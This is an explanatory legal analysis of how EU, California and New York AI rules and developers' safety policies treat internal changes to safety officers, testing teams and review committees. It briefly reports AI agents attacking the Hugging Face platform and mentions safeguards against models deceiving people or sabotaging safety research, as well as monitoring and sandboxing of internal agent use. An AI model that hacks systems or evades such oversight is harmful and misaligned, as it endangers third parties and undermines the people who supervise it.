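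Compared with the Code, this duty applies earlier, has no materiality test and leaves the decision to someone other than the provider. It still doesn't cover unplanned changes such as a resignation, because it applies only to changes the provider intends. Annex VII seems to address this problem for changes to the AI system itself, where the provider must also report if it "otherwise becomes aware" of a change that could affect compliance, but it doesn't repeat those words for the quality management system. The notified body may find out about departures through its periodic audits, for which the provider must give access to its premises and share all necessary information.

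The rule also doesn't cover all high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, it can apply to biometric systems, but providers of systems for areas such as education and recruitment do their own assessments, without a notified body. The rule is not yet in practical use, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same law extended the change-reporting duty to cover products such as medical devices, where a notified body assesses them.

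### Why general-purpose models have no equivalent

The simplest explanation is that nobody approves a general-purpose model before release. A notified body needs to know about changes because they might invalidate its decision. The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report but does not certify either, so a reorganisation cannot put a certificate in doubt.

This difference comes from how the Act developed. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk rules take their notified bodies and certificates from EU product law, while under the later chapter the Commission supervises providers directly.

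The Code's drafters could not have created a certification system, because a code of practice only explains how to meet duties already in the Act. Their chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but don't say what these were. However, the drafters did ask signatories to give the AI Office every new framework. Asking for a short notice of major internal changes would not have gone much further, so legal limits only partly explain why the Code doesn't ask for one.

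Capacity may also be part of the reason. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and a smaller unit would struggle to examine every reorganisation. Yet they expected few companies to have these obligations, so a duty limited to important changes should produce a manageable number of notices. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it strengthened the rule for regulated products but added nothing similar for general-purpose models.

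The result can be odd for a company that makes both models and products. If a frontier developer used its own model to build an emotion-recognition system, the system might need a third-party assessment, which the Omnibus makes the responsibility of the AI Office, with a notified body doing the work. The developer would then have to report a planned change to the product's accountability framework, but not a similar change to the arrangements for the far more powerful model it runs on.

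### The four example changes

For change A, the four-month vacancy, the company should ask what the executive was due to do in that time. If the framework requires her approval for a risk assessment and a release is coming up, the company has grounds for an early Framework assessment, unless a deputy has the authority to act. If nothing is due, the company can reasonably wait. The vacancy alone is unlikely to require a Model Report update. That changes if the company listed the vacancy as a condition under Measure 7.2(2), or if the executive resigned over the quality of the safety work.

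Change B, the fall from 40 testers to 22, fits the adherence limb best, provided the framework commits the company to a definite amount of testing. The company might answer that automated tools now do the work of the 18 lost testers. That may be true, and the Code lets the company make that judgement first. Because the losses are gradual, the grounds probably arise when managers can see that the team will miss or shorten a promised test. The change is less likely to undermine the existing Model Report, because the team was at full strength when it assessed the model. Appendix 3.4 will apply to the next full assessment, when the company will have to show that 22 people are enough.

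For change C, the company's duties depend largely on the order in which it acts. If it removes the committee's veto while the framework still requires one, it has stopped following its framework and has clear grounds for an assessment. If it rewrites the framework first, removing the veto complies with the new text. The AI Office will receive that text, but the company must carry out an early assessment only if it has reason to think that the weaker process is materially less adequate. The Model Report may not need an update either, because its account of the release decision is still accurate. It would need one if the report's justification relied on the committee to stop the model's use if new dangers appeared.

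Change D, the move under the head of product, is the least likely to reopen the risk assessment. Nobody has left, the company can still run every test, and the loss of independence may never show in a document. Grounds for an assessment might appear later, for example if the head of product overruled the testers or halved the time for an evaluation. Under Annex VII, by contrast, a provider that planned to change the reporting lines in its approved quality management system would have to tell the notified body beforehand, even if it thought the change was trivial.

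## California's SB 53: publishing changes to a safety framework

Under SB 53, the main audience for a safety framework is the public. A large frontier developer publishes its framework on its website, and when it makes a material modification it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The trigger is a change to the document, not to the organisation. A company can lose its safety officer or half its testing team without announcing anything, provided that it doesn't rewrite the framework. But the company must also comply with the framework, so it may break the law by leaving an outdated text in place. (New York's RAISE Act has matching provisions.)

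### What the framework must cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a framework must cover the developer's organisation as well as its tests. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

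Section 22757.12(a) requires the company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. Item 4 is the review of risk assessments before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and a committee's veto would most naturally appear there. Item 6 is how the company revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. Item 9 is the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework.

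None of the ten items requires a responsible officer, a minimum number of staff or a particular reporting line. A company could describe its approach to governance in one sentence or ten pages. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes when implementation begins.

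OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and on how the company approves changes to the text. The full European framework, which the AI Office sees, is longer than the public document, so a reorganisation could make the full version wrong while the public one stays accurate. OpenAI would then have to correct the European text but would have nothing to publish in California.

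### What a company must do after an internal change

Suppose a company's safety committee loses its power to block releases. If the published framework says only that "senior staff review safety results before each release", that statement is still true, so the company doesn't have to publish a change. The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it can decide that the wording is fine, and it doesn't have to publish the review.

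If the framework says the committee approves every release, that statement is no longer true. The company can amend the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not define "material". Correcting a team's name would probably not qualify. Replacing "approves" with "advises on" is an equally small edit, but the company would struggle to call it immaterial because it changes who can stop a release. In the justification, the company must explain why it changed the text, but it doesn't have to state whether its models are now less safe.

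If the company leaves the untrue text unchanged, it risks breaching its own framework, most clearly when it releases a model without the approval it promised there. Good faith is no defence to this breach, because the law's good-faith exception covers only false statements. The breach is easier to prove when the company has promised to do something than when it has only described a state of affairs. If a framework mentions "a team of 40" and the team falls to 22, the description is wrong, but it is less clear that the company has failed to comply with anything.

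The second risk is violating section 22757.12(e), which bars a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, or about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. An exception protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected.

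An outdated web page may or may not break this rule. The exception applies to a statement that "was made" in good faith, and a description of the committee that was accurate in March was presumably honest then, even if the committee lost its veto in July. The Attorney General could reply that the company keeps making the statement as long as the page is up. The case against the company would be simpler if it repeated the description later, for instance in a report on a new model, knowing that the committee had become advisory.

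Item 6 lets companies write a better trigger for themselves. If a framework promises a review whenever the responsible officer leaves, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable. Even a general promise may have some effect. OpenAI's framework describes the company's current "technical and organizational processes" and adds that "we will update this [framework] as our processes and regulatory requirements change". On a natural reading, OpenAI has to update the text after a reorganisation that changes those processes, although the sentence sets no deadline.

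### Why an internal change does not reopen a risk assessment

SB 53 has no equivalent to the Code's duty to update a Model Report when the report's reasoning no longer holds. Two other documents contain information about risk assessments, but an internal change does not require a developer to produce either one.

| Part | Modified framework | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
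| Trigger | The company materially modifies its framework | The company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | The calendar |
| Recipient | The public | The public | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Deadline | 30 days | Before or at deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Content | The new text and a justification | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
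| Consequence | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |

An internal change does not alter the model, so the company does not have to publish a new transparency report. The report on its next model may contain some hints of the change, such as fewer assessments than before because a team was depleted, but it could come many months later.

The internal-use summaries are more promising. Developers now use their own models as agents on a large scale, and the risk depends partly on the people who supervise them. If a company dismissed half of those people, a competent assessment of internal use would account for the loss, and the state would receive a summary of that assessment. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without requiring a new assessment when staff leave or specifying that the summary must cover staffing. The yearly review doesn't require one either, because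 it covers the framework and not any model.

### Redactions and penalties

Companies can redact what they publish for the reasons given earlier, such as protecting trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the AI Office, no Californian agency receives that text automatically, so the state may have to demand it in an investigation. A redaction must be "necessary" for its purpose. A company could plausibly justify hiding the size of its security team, but hiding whether a committee can block a release would be harder to justify.

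Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with at least 3 percent in the EU. The law doesn't specify how to count violations when a framework has been wrong for months and the company has released several models in that time.

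The penalty section covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to comply with the framework, but it doesn't mention the yearly review. To penalise a company for skipping one, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company had committed to the review in its framework. The framework is likely to include that commitment, because item 6 requires the company to describe how it revisits the text.

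### Employees as a source of information

If a company doesn't change its framework, the state is most likely to learn of an internal change from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for taking certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most people on a testing team. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

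To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules. A shrinking team would rarely be enough to show a specific danger. A broken commitment is easier to report because the employee doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. For example, a tester can report managers for skipping a biological test that the framework commits the company to running. But the law may not protect her if the framework never mentioned the test.

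Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for these protections. The definition refers to employees and doesn't mention contractors or former staff, though former staff may know most about why a team broke up. Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary of them, so readers may learn that employees have complained but not about which company.

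### Complaints and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The public allegations have come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, and concern OpenAI's treatment of its models rather than its staff.

In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that the protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said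 it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. He criticised OpenAI for not admitting that it had released the model without following its plan or updating it first.

Whoever is right about the model, a company could use the same defence after an internal change, saying that "approval" by a committee had always meant a recommendation. It could then avoid both publishing a modification and admitting a breach.

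*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It had not published tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53 and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Outsiders can spot a missing tier by reading the company's website, but they have no similar way to discover that a committee has stopped meeting.

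The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In November it sued OpenAI over the summer's hacking incidents, in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint does allege misconduct similar to what SB 53 prohibits, claiming that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The office may have preferred the older laws because they allow a court to order a company to change its behaviour, while SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its transparency rules.

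The lawsuit also suggests that it can be hard to get information from a company that has no duty to volunteer it. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

### What SB 1047 would have required

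According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, responded that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

SB 1047 dealt with responsible officers much more directly. The version the legislature passed would have required a developer to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors complied with its safety protocol. Every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement for the Attorney General certifying compliance and describing how they had verified compliance. Independent auditors would also have examined whether the designated personnel had real authority.

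Even so, the bill did not require a company to notify the state when one of those people left. A long vacancy would have breached the duty to designate someone, and an executive who signed the next statement without checking would have taken a personal risk. But the state might not have learned of the vacancy until the end of the year. The bill's main advantage over SB 53 would have been that a company could not avoid the subject by writing a vague framework.

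Newsom did not single out these provisions in his veto message. In a passage quoted by a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols but rejected a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. SB 53 therefore concentrates on producing evidence. It omits both the designated personnel and the signed statement.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further. California's legislative session has since ended, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so any further amendment will have to wait for the next session.

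### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could override much of SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning that federal law takes precedence. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

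Two newer proposals in Congress would pre-empt state laws. A bipartisan House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither is known to have become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 remains in force.

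If either passed, its wording would determine how much of SB 53 remained in force. If a federal law displaced the framework duty without replacing it, a company's published promises about officers and committees would become voluntary again.

### The four example changes

SB 53 doesn't require a responsible officer, so the four-month vacancy in change A doesn't by itself trigger any duty under the law. If the framework says that the executive signs every risk assessment, the company breaches the framework by completing an assessment without her signature or that of an authorised deputy. If no assessment is due in those months, the vacancy can begin and end without the company publishing anything. Replacing her name in the framework with her successor's would be an amendment, but probably not a material one.

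Change B, the fall from 40 testers to 22, also goes unreported unless the framework gives the size of the team or commits the company to work that 22 people cannot do. If the company commits in its framework to a full set of tests before every release and then skips some, it has failed to comply, and the remaining testers, as covered employees, can report this. If it instead drops the commitment before the release, it has to publish the weaker framework and justify the change, since requiring fewer tests would almost certainly be a material modification.

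Change C is the most likely to become public. If the framework gives the committee a veto, the company must amend the text and publish its reasons, or risk a breach the first time it releases a model over the committee's objection. The company can remove the veto without publishing anything if the framework mentions only "review". OpenAI is also bound by an agreement it signed with the Attorney General in 2025, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

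In change D, the team's new name needs a correction at most. If the framework describes the testers as independent of product teams, moving them under the head of product makes that description false, and removing it would be a material modification. If the framework doesn't cover reporting lines, the company has nothing to publish, and a tester who thinks the move has made her work less independent would find it hard to identify a violation to report.

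## New York's RAISE Act: the disclosure statement and its renewal

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to give a state regulator three contacts and to file again when the reported information changes materially. SB 53 has no such duty, and the EU Code lets a company describe its safety organisation without naming anyone. In New York, replacing one contact can therefore require a new filing even if the company's safety framework is still accurate. But the contacts only have to receive official inquiries, and none needs a role in safety.

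### Where the framework rules differ from California's

Section 1421 of New York's General Business Law repeats most of SB 53's framework rules, including the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification with a justification. In California, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This difference could matter for internal changes because one of the ten subjects is the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its safety processes.

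A single sentence about governance might be enough in California, but it would be hard to describe as the detailed account New York requires. New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and so could challenge a framework for vagueness even if it were accurate. A company that has to explain in detail how it decides on releases can't easily leave out whether a committee can block one. The more detail a framework includes, the more internal changes would make it inaccurate.

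Lawyers have treated the difference as minor. New York copied its framework requirements from California, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and another law firm, Davis Polk (2026), describes the frameworks in both states as detailed. The words "in detail" also don't clearly require a company to name an officer or give the size of a team. Still, most companies will probably write one framework for both states, so if New York enforced a higher standard, readers in California would benefit too.

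Section 1422 gives New York's regulator slightly more influence over the confidential summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models. A company in California can choose a reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule, but a company in New York needs the regulator's agreement. The regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share such reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. As in California, a company does not have to make a new assessment when it loses staff.

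### What the company files

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the text of section 1428. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must also pay its share of the cost of administering the Act. The statement has to identify:

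- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and each of its offices in New York;
- its owners, meaning anyone with 5 percent or more of a private company (now or in the past five years), or 50 percent or more of a public one;
- a first, second and third point of contact, with their contact details.

| Part | What section 1428 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
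| Trigger | Two years pass, ownership of the model changes hands, or there is a material change to the reported information | What counts as a "material change" |
| Recipient | The office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed | Whether the public can obtain the statements themselves |
| Deadline | "Whenever" the change occurs | Whether the company has any time to prepare the filing |
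| Content | The four items above and "all the information required by the office" | How much more the office may ask for |
| Consequence | $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information | Whether the Attorney General can also seek a larger penalty |

Read literally, "whenever" gives the company no time to update its statement after a material change. The statement stops being current that day, and the company is then operating its model without a current statement. A court might allow a reasonable period, and the office could set one by rule.

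The office can impose the daily penalty after notice and a hearing. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the duty covers. But updating a contact costs almost nothing, so a company gains little by waiting.

The Attorney General might be able to seek much more than the daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. The Act's million-dollar penalties apply when a company fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). A disclosure statement plausibly fits that description, and section 1428 allows other penalties in addition to its own. A company could answer that it "files" the statement rather than transmitting it, and that the legislature set a separate daily penalty for this failure. Neither section expressly gives anyone the power to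 suspend a model.

The office's published list must leave out the contacts, so outsiders wouldn't see from it that a contact had changed. They might be able to get the statement itself through a public records request. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from such requests but doesn't list disclosure statements in that exemption. General exemptions, such as those for personal privacy, could still apply.

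### What a new contact tells the regulator

The Act requires the point of contact only to receive inquiries about the Act from the office or other government bodies, not to answer them. A company could therefore name its general counsel or someone who handles government relations. The resignation of its responsible officer would make the statement out of date only if she were the named contact. A company might have to file because a lobbyist it had named as the contact changed jobs, but not because it lost half its safety team.

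Even when the responsible officer is a contact, the office may learn very little from the new filing. The company has to name the new contact, but it doesn't have to explain why it replaced the old one or say who has taken over her other duties. Developers must explain more in the Code's changelog and in the justification for a modified framework. The office could compare the old and new statements and, on its own initiative, ask whether the company also has a new head of safety.

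The duty also depends on whether the change is "material", a term the Act does not define. Davis Polk gives a change in ownership as an example. For contacts, the natural test is whether the office can still reach someone who will deal with its inquiries. Losing the first contact would probably be material by that test, while replacing the third might not be, though a cautious company would file in both cases. A departing person's importance to safety would not matter under this test.

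### The senior personnel requirement that New York dropped

An earlier version of the Act, a 2025 New York State Senate print, required companies to write a "safety and security protocol", the predecessor of the framework, which had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". If a company modified the protocol after its yearly review, it had to publish the new version and send a copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The print did not limit this duty to material modifications. A company that named its officer in the protocol would probably have had to tell the state about a successor, though it could have avoided this by designating a job title instead.

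The same print also required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. An independent auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel. The audit would have covered cases where an officer kept her title but lost her authority, which a list of names and addresses cannot show.

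Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the original article. According to Cooley, the amendment dropped the requirements to designate senior compliance personnel and undergo a yearly audit. It also dropped the Act's own protections for employees who report safety concerns, although California's law has such protections. Attorney General Letitia James has nevertheless publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

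Hochul is not known to have given a reason for removing the personnel requirement. Her general complaint was that the bill dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That complaint hardly explains the removal, because a duty to designate senior personnel is more specific than the reference to "internal governance practices" that replaced it. The agreed changes quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) concern incident reports and the new office.

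Lawmakers most likely wanted to match California's SB 53, which had no such requirement. Some lawyers see the two versions as similar. Borgia, for example, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the protocol and the framework have a lot in common, though the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. But for internal changes the difference is large, because the final Act doesn't require a company to make any senior person responsible for compliance.

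### What the office could require without a new law

The office may be able to restore part of what the amendment removed. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Polk reads this as allowing the department to ask for more than the listed items. If the office added a question about who is responsible for carrying out the safety framework, the answer would become part of the reported information. Section 1428 would then require a new filing after any material change to that answer, and its existing penalty would apply to this duty.

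Section 1429 offers a second route by letting the office adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. One example in the section is having developers send their frameworks to the office, which would give New York its own copy of each new version, as the AI Office has under the Code. California's law gives its agency no similar rulemaking power, according to Cooley.

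A question about internal governance would fit the Act, even though the listed items all identify the developer or help the office reach it. A company could reasonably argue that any extra information requested in a section about registration should be of the same kind. But the legislature's findings, in the amendment published by the New York State Senate, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" that give the government timely information, and internal governance is already a subject that a framework must cover.

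The wording of section 1429 is also open to dispute. "May consider" is weaker than "may impose", and the examples concern incidents, plans and documents, not staff. But the list is expressly not exhaustive, and the sentence before it gives the office a general power to make rules.

The repeal is probably the company's best argument. The legislature removed the duty to designate senior personnel, and an agency should not restore it by rule. New York's highest court enforced a similar limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue.

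This argument is strong against a rule ordering companies to appoint a responsible officer, but weaker against asking whether they have one, because a company without an officer could answer "none" and still comply. A rule on headcount would also be a reporting requirement, but the office would have to choose and defend a threshold, such as a fall of a quarter within six months. A duty to redo a risk assessment after staff leave would be the hardest to justify, because the extra power in section 1429 covers only "reporting or publication".

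Davis Polk notes that any regulations would have to go through notice and comment, which would give developers a chance to object. The office might try to avoid this by adding a question to its form. A company could argue that a question backed by daily penalties is in effect a regulation and needs the same procedure.

### What the office has done so far

In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office, the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and the unit was still hiring, EconoTimes reports.

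As of early December, DIGIT is not known to have proposed a rule on safety staffing or issued guidance on what counts as a material change. The department may become more ambitious. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. Large frontier developers also pay for DIGIT's work on the Act, so DIGIT may depend less on the state budget than other regulators do.

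Lawmakers could settle the question themselves. DIGIT must produce its first annual report in 2028 and can use it to recommend changes to the Act. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would give regulators more power to scrutinise model development and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Auditors could discover an empty post or a depleted team without waiting for the company to report it, but they could fault the company only if the law or the framework set a relevant standard.

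### The four example changes

The effect of change A, the resignation of the executive responsible for the framework, depends on whether she is one of the three contacts. If she is the first contact, the company should renew its statement. It could name a lawyer in her place the next day, and the statement would be current even if the safety post stayed vacant for four months. If the company left her name in the statement for those four months, daily penalties could total about $120,000. If she was never a contact, the statement doesn't change. A question on the form about the responsible officer would close this gap, and the company would probably have to file twice, once when she left and again when her successor started.

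Change B, the fall from 40 testers to 22, does not affect the statement, which contains nothing about staff numbers. If one of the 18 testers who left were a contact, the office would learn of only that departure. Even if DIGIT asked for the size of the team, the company could treat each loss as immaterial, because only about three people leave each month. The office would need to specify what percentage loss, over what period, counts as material.

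Change C, in which the safety committee loses its veto, doesn't affect the statement either, because the contacts stay the same. The change matters more for the framework, which must describe in detail how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. A framework that mentions only "review" by a committee is easier to challenge in New York than in California. If the framework gives the committee a veto, the company must publish an amendment or risk breaching the framework, as under SB 53.

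In change D, the company renames the safety team and moves it under the head of product. The statement must list the names under which the company does business, but not those of its teams, so the new name doesn't require a filing. The new reporting line doesn't require one either. DIGIT could ask on its form who supervises the head of testing, and the company would then have to report the move if it was material. The move would not be material if the test were whether the office can still reach the company, so DIGIT would also have to define "material change" in terms of safety.

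## What developers' own safety policies promise when officers, teams or committees change

New York dropped its requirement to designate senior compliance personnel, but Anthropic has promised since 2023 to have such an officer. It does not promise to tell anyone when that officer leaves. OpenAI's framework for complying with California's law and the EU Code puts no single officer in charge, so OpenAI has no equivalent departure to announce. Both companies promise to publish important changes to the text of their policies. Anthropic also promises regular public reports on changes in how it limits risk, though it is unclear whether losing staff counts as such a change.

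### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest known, took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, "a designated member of staff who is responsible for the implementation of this policy". Anthropic has promised to appoint such an officer since the policy's first version, according to Williams and Freund. It retained that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but dropped a much larger promise to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

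The officer has six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy when needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources";
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance;
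- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy.

The officer and the chief executive also jointly approve each Risk Report, the company's regular public account of the dangers its models pose, and propose any change to the policy. An empty post would therefore hold up both the reports and policy changes.

Anthropic does not say in the policy who appoints or removes the officer, how long the officer serves or who acts in the officer's absence. It does not promise to tell the public, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects most of the board) when the officer changes. The officer may also hold another job, and nothing in the policy would stop Anthropic from making its head of research the officer as well. If it did, it could lose the presumption of compliance under the EU Code.

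Whether a vacancy breaks the promise depends on the meaning of "maintain the position". The company could say that the position still exists while it looks for a successor, but the policy describes the position as a member of staff, which suggests that someone must hold it. The sensible reading allows a short gap but not a long one, although the policy sets no limit.

The duty to oversee "sufficient resources" is the closest thing in the policy to a general staffing commitment. The policy sets no minimum, and the officer is the first to judge what is sufficient. The only headcount in the policy is a requirement that at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. Anthropic introduced that number in version 3.4 to replace a promise to share the full text with all staff who hold regular clearance.

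### Whether a staffing change belongs in a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises to keep its risk-limiting measures as each report describes them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. Each new report must cover noteworthy changes to the company's "risk mitigation practices" and explain what those changes mean for overall risk.

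This is the closest the policy comes to a duty to report an internal change. It also covers temporary deviations, so the company would have to report a lapse that began and ended between two reports. But the policy doesn't define "noteworthy" or "risk mitigation practices", or say whether those practices include staffing.

There is a good textual argument that a change in personnel or governance usually isn't a change in mitigations. The policy calls for the company to document its mitigations in three areas: security, deployment safeguards and alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developer intends. It doesn't mention governance there, whereas the EU Code expressly treats governance as a kind of mitigation. The policy lists tests of a model's capabilities under a separate heading, as evidence about the risk. By this logic, a company that loses half its testers has less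 evidence, but its mitigations haven't changed.

On the other side, changes are measured against whatever Anthropic discussed in its previous report. If that report described analysts who investigate suspicious accounts, dismissing them would change a practice Anthropic had discussed. Reports must also include "any other considerations material to our risk analysis", and Anthropic says it intends them to be candid about its state of preparedness. If cutting the testing team by almost half had made new test results less reliable, a report that relied on those results without mentioning the cuts would be hard to call candid.

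Whether a departure counts as a change in mitigation depends on the person's job. Losing staff who operate a safeguard counts, at least if the last report described their work. Losing testers probably doesn't, but a serious loss of testers belongs in the report as a material consideration. The case for counting a departure is weakest for the Responsible Scaling Officer, unless Anthropic had relied on the officer's role in arguing that a risk was under control.

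Automation narrows the duty further, because the fewer people a safeguard needs, the less often a departure will change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models, with headings for automated monitoring, sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) and classifiers that block dangerous actions. The report also has a section on changes to the wording of the Responsible Scaling Policy, including "governance and review changes around Risk Reports", but that section does not cover changes in the people who carry out the policy.

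A reader could wait about seven months to learn of a change. Each report describes the company as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If a team loses its leader the day after that date, the company need not mention it until the next report, which can come up to six months after the current one. The company can also redact the public version for reasons including trade secrets and personal privacy, but it must disclose that it has done so.

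### When Anthropic has to reassess its risks

The three-to-six-month schedule requires Anthropic to reassess risk as well as publish, because each report must contain a fresh assessment of overall risk. This duty covers every model on the market on the coverage date, even one that hasn't changed. By contrast, a company can usually skip the EU Code's six-monthly update when only its organisation has changed. Any internal change at Anthropic will therefore be followed by a new risk assessment of some kind, whether or not the company considers the change important.

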